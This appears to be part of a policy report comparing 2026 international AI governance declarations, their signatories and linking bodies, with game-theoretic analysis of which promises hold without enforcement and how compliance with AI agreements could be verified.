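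## Who signs which text, and the bodies that link them

When several governments make the same promise to another government, that government is less exposed if one president changes course. In autumn 2026, 29 states signed at least one of three new texts: the Call for Control in September, and the Paris Call and the San Francisco Declaration in November. Ten of the 29 signed two and, according to the published lists, none signed all three.

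### Twenty-nine states and three texts

The table combines three lists. The President of the Republic of Finland posted the list for the Call for Control on 21 September, the Paris list comes from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) gives the San Francisco list.

| Texts signed | States |
|---|---|
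| Call for Control and Paris Call | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway |
| Call for Control and San Francisco | Australia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
| Paris Call and San Francisco | Japan, United Kingdom |
| Call for Control only | Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye |
| Paris Call only | France, Sierra Leone |
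| San Francisco only | India, Israel, Qatar, South Korea, United States |
| All three | None |

The European Commission's president also signed the Call for Control. That text and the Paris Call cover the same subjects (a Jaccard index of 1), but they share only 5 of their 24 distinct signatories (an index of about 0.21). The other two pairs of texts have even less overlap in signatories.

Later signatures could change these counts, because the Call for Control stayed open to other leaders. At its launch, the Finnish president's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. One more country may have joined overnight, or 21 could be a miscount, since the original list has 21 names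 besides the Commission president's and two of them are Finnish. If Japan or the United Kingdom joined, that state would be on all three lists.

The San Francisco list may also have grown. Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report citing the Financial Times, said on 16 November that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were likely to sign that week. Science and Technology Daily still counted the United States and nine others on 25 November, and Bureaucracy Times listed the same ten on 3 December. If the three European states sign, the San Francisco list will have 13 states, of which five are also on the Call for Control and three on the Paris Call. The Netherlands will then be the first state on all three. Guancha also reports that some EU members fear Washington's rules are broad enough to limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology, which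 might explain a delay.

A country that is missing from a list of signatories has not necessarily refused to sign. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, describe how Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, recruited Canada's Mark Carney by text message, and Carney agreed within ten minutes. A list assembled this way partly reflects who knows whom. The United Kingdom wasn't on it, but on 12 November it agreed a separate statement with Norway covering computing power, defence, AI security and international governance (UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). It also signed the Paris Call on 9 November and the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November.

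Britain, Japan, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the American-led text and one of the two that the United States did not join. This fits a September report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which found that many middle powers join several AI forums without picking a side. Zhang (2026), in *《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势*, cites that finding against the San Francisco Declaration, which he considers an attempt to split the world into camps. But the attempt has had little success so far if half of the declaration's signatories have also joined a different group.

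The absence of the United States and China from the Paris Call and the Call for Control matters much more than that of other states. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported in July that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The states behind the two calls therefore have at most about 10% of it between them.

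Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Call, which partly makes up for this. They and Cohere are the only companies to have signed the White House commitments, the Seoul Commitments and the Paris Call. Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia signed the first two but not the Paris Call, and none of the three Chinese companies that signed in Seoul signed it either. An American company's signature can't replace its government's, because the US government can stop a developer from sharing a model abroad whatever the developer has promised, as the June directive against Anthropic showed.

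### Does a longer list mean weaker wording?

The United States, China and Russia all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did 23 of the 29 states in the table above. The declaration contains no specific safety duty, and on security it does little more than recognize the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Daily Sabah counted 86 countries when the text came out, and the AI Impact Summit list now has 87, so signing late seems to have been easy. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, took the American signature as a sign of a global shift toward voluntary safety measures, which seems overstated because the earlier summit declarations were also voluntary.

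The total scores, out of 15, from the earlier comparison of ten texts allow a rough test of whether texts with more signatories have weaker wording.

| Text | States | United States and China | Highest score on a theme | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | 9 | Neither | 3 | 5 |
| Call for Control | 20 | Neither | 3 | 5 |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 | Both | 2 | 4 |
| New Delhi Declaration | 87 | Both | 1 | 1 |
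| UN resolution 78/265 | 193 | Both | 2 | 8 |

Across the five texts, the rank correlation between number of states and highest score is about −0.8, where −1 would mean that every text with more states had a lower highest score. The correlation between number of states and total score is about 0.05, which is almost no relationship. Larger groups therefore seem to avoid precise clauses, but they don't necessarily cover less. Five texts are far too few to prove this, though. The two texts with the most precise clauses are also the two that neither the United States nor China signed, so the number of states may matter less than whether rivals are among them.

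The talks between Washington and Beijing support that second explanation. If size were the main problem, two governments should be able to write the most precise text. Yet after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump offered only the phrase "joint guardrails", and the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reported. The Call for Control had used nearly the same words in September, but followed them with three requests.

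The texts of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, fit the first explanation better. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. By then the initiative's founding declaration, with its mild wording on protecting technology, had 24 signatories. Only ten have signed the firmer San Francisco Declaration. The wording gets firmer as the group gets smaller, and China has signed none of the three. But the San Francisco text is the newest, and it may attract more signatures.

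A larger group can agree to more specific commitments than a smaller one. At the Seoul summit in 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day (Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024)). The larger group agreed to work on shared risk thresholds. Vague wording can also put countries off signing. In February 2025 the British government declined to sign that month's Paris summit declaration, partly because it found the text lacking in practical clarity on global governance. The United States didn't sign either, though China did.

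### The bodies between the texts

A declaration has no staff, so if its signatories want a common test or a joint report, some organisation has to produce it. Five bodies do most of this work or hope to.

| Body | Members | Task | Main output so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7, with the OECD | Seven states and the EU in the G7, 38 states in the OECD | G7 leaders set aims and the OECD runs the reporting | Hiroshima Code, published company reports |
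| International Network | Nine states and the EU | Make measurements of advanced AI comparable | Joint tests |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Assess the evidence on AI | Preliminary report, July 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Discuss AI governance | One session, with another due in May 2027 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 states have signed its founding agreement | Help countries cooperate on AI | The agreement itself |

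The partnership between the G7 and the OECD is the oldest of these and has produced the most, but the G7's leaders may be losing interest in it. The OECD updated its Hiroshima reporting framework in May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. Tanner and colleagues point out that when the leaders met at Evian a month later, their texts didn't mention the Hiroshima process. The OECD can still collect company reports, but companies have less reason to send them if the governments that asked for them seem to have lost interest.

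The International Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the UK government. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science around the time of a December 2025 meeting in San Diego. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. The new name accurately describes the network's joint tests and is probably easier for the Trump administration to support.

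The Network also links the three groups of signatories better than any other body. All nine of its member states signed at least one of the autumn texts. Six signed the San Francisco Declaration, four the Paris Call and four the Call for Control. An American official who can't cite the Paris Call could still work on a common test with French and Canadian colleagues. The Network's main gap is China. In July 2026 a Chinese government research academy launched its own initiative in Geneva, inviting organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation methods and benchmarks. If the two efforts develop separately, a model could have two sets of results that nobody can compare.

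The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025, as promised in the Global Digital Compact. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel, whose members come from all five UN regions. In its first report, the panel warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act on it. But it made no policy recommendations, to avoid politicising the evidence. That is a reasonable division of labour if the Dialogue then discusses what to do about the evidence.

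The Dialogue may not last long enough to do this. The panel has a three-year remit, but the Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue. The Dialogue's participants also have different priorities. In the more than 1,500 written submissions its organisers received, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first. Most of the other groups put safety first. This may be another reason why the New Delhi Declaration says much more about access to AI than about its dangers.

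Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and China wants its headquarters in Shanghai. An agreement that founds an international organisation is normally a treaty. If this one is, its members will be more formally bound than the signatories of any of the thirteen texts, though perhaps mainly on matters such as budgets and voting. It is too early to tell whether the organisation will write rules for AI or mostly run training and joint projects.

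### From Evian to Shenzhen

The G7 summit at Evian, from 15 to 17 June 2026, opened three days after the American directive that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. The other leaders now had a practical reason to ask which countries Washington regarded as "trusted partners". Trump's Order 14409 uses that phrase for organisations that get a model early, and the Pax Silica founders use it for countries. France also invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce to a working lunch with the leaders. The talks on AI covered child safety, supply chains, sharing information about incidents, and infrastructure.

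A week later, the 35 countries signed the statement on AI opportunity at the State Department's second Pax Silica summit in Washington. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU were among ten new partners in the initiative. Three months later, those three countries and the European Commission's president signed the Call for Control, so joining an American supply-chain group didn't stop them from asking for international oversight.

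The first session of the Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, brought all UN members together with companies, researchers and civil society. The United States sent a White House adviser, who stressed economic growth and the adoption of AI. In a later expert discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some participants saw the session as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found it too abstract. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, from 17 to 20 July, the 29 countries signed the agreement on China's new organisation.

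European and Canadian leaders took the initiative in September. Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the Call for Control on the 21st. Carney proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms, and the French government pressed the UN Security Council to take up AI, which it did on the 23rd. The United States, China and Russia each have a veto there, and the Paris signatories later cited the meeting but no resolution from it. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the situation required practical solutions.

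By the end of November, European and Canadian leaders had a fairly detailed agenda without either of the main AI powers, the United States and China. Those two had begun to talk to each other but had published little. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, an article from the British think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) suggests that Britain use its G20 presidency to bring the two efforts together, and argues that guardrails against losing control of AI need both Washington and Beijing. Both countries belong to the G20, so getting them to attend shouldn't be hard; both also attended the New Delhi summit.

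### Anchors and hooks

Governments could try to merge the many texts and bodies or to connect them. *Decoding AI Governance*, a draft report that Tanner and colleagues discuss for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, proposes connecting them by treating texts as "anchors" and "hooks". A text can be both an anchor for later texts and a hook to an earlier one. For example, the Hiroshima reporting framework is an anchor for tools that help companies manage risk, and a hook where it connects to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. On this account, the texts can stay different as long as the connections are good.

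For the company behind the hypothetical model Kestrel, a useful link between the texts would be a table showing which answers in its Hiroshima report also satisfy which rules elsewhere. The company could then describe its red teaming once and reuse the description. Experts at the Brookings discussion wanted more such tables, linking national frameworks to the G7's Code, NIST's risk framework and an international standard for managing AI. They thought reconciling overlapping requirements was most burdensome for small organisations and public bodies.

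They also saw limits. If too many texts count as anchors, the label no longer helps readers decide where to start, a problem they called "anchor inflation". In their view, the OECD's AI principles came closest to a universal anchor. Shared technical formats also can't settle political differences. Two countries can exchange incident reports in the same format and still disagree about whether the developer should have released the model.

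The recent texts don't make these connections consistently. The New Delhi declaration refers only to "existing international and other initiatives", and the Call for Control welcomes "recently launched initiatives", but neither names any. The Paris text names the Hiroshima process, the Seoul Commitments, the Evian meeting, the Security Council meeting and the Call for Control, and gives the International Network a possible role in making test results comparable. It doesn't name the Bletchley or New Delhi declarations, although far more states had endorsed each of those.

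One chain of texts therefore runs from the OECD's 2019 principles through the Hiroshima Code to the Paris Call. A shorter one links the Call for Control to the Paris Call, which came seven weeks later, and these two texts are easy to compare.

| Subject | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Should have "sufficient access to assess risks" | Developers support them "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
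| Incidents | "Shared reporting of serious safety incidents" | Signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information |
| New institution | Could set standards, enable verification and convene states | Value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incident information |
| Shutting models down | Nothing | Developers commit to mechanisms for doing so |

The Paris text keeps the first three subjects of the September text but uses weaker wording on each. This is probably because the leaders in September were making demands of companies that hadn't signed, while in Paris nine companies had to sign the text themselves. The number of states doesn't explain the change, because it fell from 20 to nine, and five of the nine had signed the stronger September text.

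Having the companies there also helped, because they committed to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. Only the companies that run the models could have made this commitment, and the Call for Control has no equivalent.

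## Which promises can hold without enforcement

No court can make the Paris signatories keep their promises, but some promises hold anyway because breaking them hurts whoever breaks them. *Coordination and collaboration* (Stein, 1982) distinguishes two situations in which states do badly by acting alone. In the first, they all want to avoid the same outcome, such as radio stations drowning each other out. The solution, which Stein calls coordination, is to agree on a convention, and a state that departs from it immediately harms itself. In the second, every state gains from joint restraint but would gain more by cheating while the rest complied. The solution, which Stein calls collaboration, requires ways to detect cheating and ensure compliance.

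Scholars of international law commonly rate agreements on three scales: how strongly they bind, how precise they are, and how far they let a third party interpret and apply them. Soft law is weak on at least one of these. Relaxing any of the three makes an agreement easier to reach and leaves governments more control. Two simple examples from game theory help show which one a state can relax without the agreement breaking down.

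### Choosing a provenance format

Suppose two states each choose format A or B for marking AI-generated images. If they choose the same format, each can read the other's marks, which is worth 2 to each. If they choose differently, neither gains anything. In each pair of payoffs, State 1's comes first.

| | State 2 chooses A | State 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 chooses A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
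| **State 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Once both states have agreed on A, a state that switches to B reduces its own payoff from 2 to 0, even if no one punishes it. The agreement must define A precisely so that both states know what it is, but it needs no inspectors.

Choosing the format is harder. If State 1 already uses A and State 2 already uses B, A might be worth 3 to State 1 and 2 to State 2, while B might be worth 2 to State 1 and 3 to State 2. Either choice would still be self-enforcing, but each state wants the other to switch. Fearon argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states bargain harder when they expect an agreement to last, because they will live with its terms for longer.

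The game fits the record fairly well. Adobe, Microsoft, Google and others adopted C2PA's signed metadata without a government requiring it, whereas China and the EU each wrote their own rules. That mismatch does less harm than the game implies, because one file can carry both sets of marks.

But a shared format doesn't give anyone a reason to use it. Abbott (2000) warns in *International “Standards” and International Governance* that the role of standards varies greatly with circumstances, since some coordinate behaviour and others limit it. None of the eight platforms in the *Washington Post*'s test kept the C2PA metadata for users to inspect, although the format was public. Showing the mark puts some burden on a platform, and most of the benefit goes to other people.

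### Requiring tests before release

Now suppose each state decides whether to require safety tests. Testing slows its companies down, but an accident in either state would hurt both.

| | State 2 requires tests | State 2 skips |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 requires tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State 1 skips** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state gets 1 more by skipping, whatever the other does. If they play once, both skip and get 2, although both would have got 3 if neither had skipped.

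If they play repeatedly, a promise can hold. Let *w* be the weight a state puts on the next round compared with this one, so that at *w* = 0.6 a payoff of 10 next round is worth 6 now. Each state requires tests until it sees the other skip, and then never requires them again. Complying for good is worth

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − w)

while skipping earns 4 once and 2 in every later round:

4 + 2w ÷ (1 − w)

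Complying is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 2w, which means *w* ≥ 0.5.

If the other state notices one round later, the cheat collects 4 twice:

4 + 4w + 2w² ÷ (1 − w)

If the other state notices cheating a round late, complying is at least as good as cheating only when 3 ≥ 4 − 2w², so *w* has to be at least √0.5, or about 0.71. A state with a weight of 0.6 gets 7.5 from complying, 7.0 from cheating if the other state notices at once, and 8.2 from cheating if the other state notices a round late. With a delay of two rounds, the threshold for *w* rises to 0.79.

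In each case, the other state responds to a breach by no longer requiring tests, and only the delay before it does so differs. Reporting and verification can therefore sustain a promise even where nobody can impose a penalty. A testing agreement needs someone to check compliance more than it needs legal force.

The weight a government gives the future also depends on whether it expects the promise to survive. Suppose rounds last a year and a government would value next year at 0.9 times this year, but sees only a 70% chance that its rival's next leader will keep the promise. Its effective weight is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is enough for the promise to hold if the government learns of cheating at once, but too little if it learns a year later. The 70% estimate may be too high, given the revocation of Executive Order 14110.

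There is some sign of this game among companies, since several safety frameworks let a developer follow a competitor that lowers its standards.

Stein doubted that repeated play describes world politics well. States can disappear, so they can't count on another round, and the stakes are often so high that fear of exploitation makes them cheat first. The objection is serious for AI if taking the lead once could decide the contest.

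### How quickly someone has to notice

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two powers that agree to pause research that makes AI more capable, when one is six months behind the other. If the trailing power secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up, and the leader can respond only if it finds out in time.

In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of detection within those 12 months is enough to deter the follower. In Gan's units, the follower gains 0.7 if it cheats successfully and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so the expected loss from cheating (0.32 × 1.5 = 0.48) slightly exceeds the expected gain (0.68 × 0.7 = 0.476). But a follower that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of success, which a cautious government might not accept.

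The follower's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time it needs to catch up falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two, even though neither side's models have improved. Monitoring has to become more intense, and after about 19 months it costs more than the pause is worth to either side. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to about 32 months, and doubling it prevents the pause from starting. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

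Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. None of the thirteen texts includes a call for a pause, but the mechanism still matters for them. An arrangement for exchanging information that is fast enough when states sign can become too slow as computing power grows, even if its wording stays the same.

### Weights, incidents and personal data

Weight security falls between the two games because a company that loses its weights loses a valuable asset. Suppose protection against criminals costs $20 million and saves the company an expected $30 million. The company will buy that protection whether or not it has promised to. Protection against foreign states costs another $100 million, and saves the company $40 million and everyone else $90 million. The total saving of $130 million exceeds the cost, but the company's share does not, so if the company promises to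 buy this protection, someone needs to check that it does.

Anthropic's 2025 security measures fit this pattern, since they were meant to stop criminals but not states that target the company. The low compliance score for weight security fits less well, unless companies do more than they disclose. Governments have not reliably made up for this shortfall either. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) notes that the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models in January 2025. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

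Whether a promise to share information can hold without enforcement depends on the kind of information. A company that warns its rivals about a flaw in software they all use also protects itself, because attackers who break into one company may reach its partners. An incident report mostly helps others and embarrasses the sender, so everyone would rather receive reports than send them. The Frontier Model Forum's members have signed an agreement to share vulnerabilities and threats, whereas the United States and China have yet to show that their incident channel works. This difference matches what the games predict, though the two governments also trust each other less than the companies do.

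A government that protects its own residents' personal data benefits whatever other governments do, so it doesn't need a reciprocal promise, and neither game applies. Its difficulty is enforcing its rules against companies abroad. Clearview, a US company, called the Dutch data protection authority's fine unenforceable, for example.

### Where the games mislead

Testing may be a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt and capability races as a prisoner's dilemma. The testing game becomes a stag hunt if the payoff for being the only state to skip tests is 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because customers avoid untested models. A state that expects the other to require tests will then require them too. It needs reassurance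 more than a threat, although reports would help in either game.

Adding more states weakens the threat. The payoffs in the testing game follow a simple rule: a state gets 2, plus 2 times the share of other states that require tests, minus 1 if it requires them itself. With two states, the victim of cheating gets 1 and can raise that to 2 by giving up on tests. With ten states and one cheat, each of the other nine gets

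2 + 2 × (8 ÷ 9) − 1 ≈ 2.8

If the other states all punished the cheat by abandoning tests, they would get 2, so they will be tempted to overlook the cheating. If they do, a second state may notice.

Governments also rely on companies to run the tests. If a state keeps its promise to require testing but one of its companies does it poorly, a rival state may be unable to tell this from cheating by the state. Chesterman argues that private companies make many of the most consequential decisions about frontier AI, while agreements between states bind those companies only indirectly. In the Global Digital Compact, governments commit to keeping their digital laws consistent with human rights law but only "call on" companies to respect human rights.

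The games also assume that both states see the same payoffs. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always chose the safe option could expect 59 points each, while two who always took risks could expect 68 points each multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Racing together is therefore worse for both only if the chance of disaster is above 1 − 59/68, or about 13%. If one government puts the risk at 30% and the other at 5%, only the first sees a dilemma. Better evidence about the risk might persuade the second to sign, but better inspections won't.

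### What inspectors could check

The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* tracks international initiatives and lists none that covers compliance mechanisms. Researchers have gone further than governments on such mechanisms.

Some promises are fairly easy to check. A company can't hide a public release, so to find out whether it tested a model before releasing it, an inspector needs only the test records and proof that the tested model is the released one. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights could provide that proof. Promises about training or internal use are much harder to check, because a developer could do either in secret.

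Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the harder job in two. Inspectors have to confirm that a state's declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and that it has no undeclared ones. They propose six largely independent ways of doing this:

- security features built into the chips, which log what the chips do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
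- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The three that rely on people could start with relatively little preparation, though how well they work depends on how loyal the cheating party's staff are. The three that rely on technology could give stronger evidence, but a determined state could probably get around them until engineers solve several open problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly finds that treaty proposals depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as cryptographic proof of what a developer trained.

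Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a hidden data centre can be before inspectors miss it. They measure size in H100s, a widely used AI chip. A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size, so satellites can usually find it. At 1,000, the cooling units look like those on a supermarket. At 100, the whole site fits in a 12-metre container.

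Kestrel's training run gives a sense of what this limit means. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40% efficiency, 10,000 of them would need

2.7 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.8 million seconds, or about 78 days.

The smallest site that satellites can reliably find could train a model with dangerous hacking skills in under three months. A site a tenth that size would need more than two years, but better training methods keep reducing the computation required.

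Those limits also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors couldn't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Tracking chips from the factory is more promising, because few companies make the most advanced ones. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that around a million would remain unaccounted for even after more work, enough for many hidden sites.

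Governments could practise verification on a smaller problem, chip exports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what, and suggests that the same tools could later support international agreements. These checks would not stop violations, but they would detect them, which is what matters in the testing game.

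Fast checks also limit what a state can gain by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that if verification works in nearly real time, a state that breaks an agreement has perhaps hours to do something decisive. But inspections reveal secrets. Gan counts only the financial cost of monitoring, and acknowledges earlier research which found that arms control is rare partly because the openness it requires can threaten a state's security.

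### One institution or many forums

Someone has to do the checking, and in the Call for Control, which the President of the Republic of Finland published, leaders asked UN members to explore an institution for this. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) had already used the history of other treaties to compare a central body with scattered ones.

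A central body has more power than scattered ones. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Scattered bodies can work against each other. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, governments encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and took decades to correct this. A single body is also cheaper to attend, which matters to small states and charities that can't send someone to every meeting.

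Central bodies are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. A central body can also fail all at once. Lobbyists need to target only one body, although powerful companies and states can afford to staff every forum in a network. A central body may also have to weaken its rules to get every major power to join. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement did this so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left.

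When several forums cover an issue, states can take it to whichever one suits them. Rich countries moved intellectual property out of a UN trade body that developing countries preferred, and eventually into the WTO. But campaigners against landmines also got their treaty by leaving a slow forum for a new one. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, and recommended watching whether the existing bodies coordinate on their own.

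Most of the replies since then favour a network, partly because a central body looks out of reach. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that several researchers consider strengthening the existing bodies more realistic than creating a new one. Tanner and colleagues recommend expanding the network instead of consolidating it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) supports this with Elinor Ostrom's research on communities that managed water and fisheries without a single authority. However, Ostrom found that the arrangements that lasted usually had people watching for cheats, and penalties that grew with repeated offences. Her work therefore supports a network with inspectors more strongly than it supports the current AI network.

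Another weakness of the current network is that it excludes many states. Chesterman cites a UN estimate from 2024 that only seven states, the members of the G7, were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred others were party to none. Excluded states can respond by creating their own institutions. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared 15 AI governance texts and bodies. They found that no established global body combined the three features China proposed: membership open to any state, no test of shared values and a focus on development. They describe WAICO as "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states build their own institution to contest the rules of existing ones.

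The two games suggest that the choice can differ by theme. Standards bodies can settle provenance formats, and it matters little if several bodies do so, as long as their formats work together. Promises about testing and incidents need a checker that rivals accept, which favours a single body with a narrow job and the United States and China as members. Such a body would be easier to negotiate than a general AI agency, but it would leave out most of the countries that an accident could harm, unless it had to share its findings with them.

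Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis, and notes that when governments discussed AI at the UN in 2024, they had little appetite for an ambitious new body and even less money for one. Wallach and colleagues propose a more modest start, a Global AI Observatory that could begin without a treaty and fill gaps such as the lack of a comprehensive international register of AI incidents. The observatory couldn't punish anyone, but it could help other states learn of broken promises sooner. It would still depend on companies and governments to report things they would rather keep quiet.
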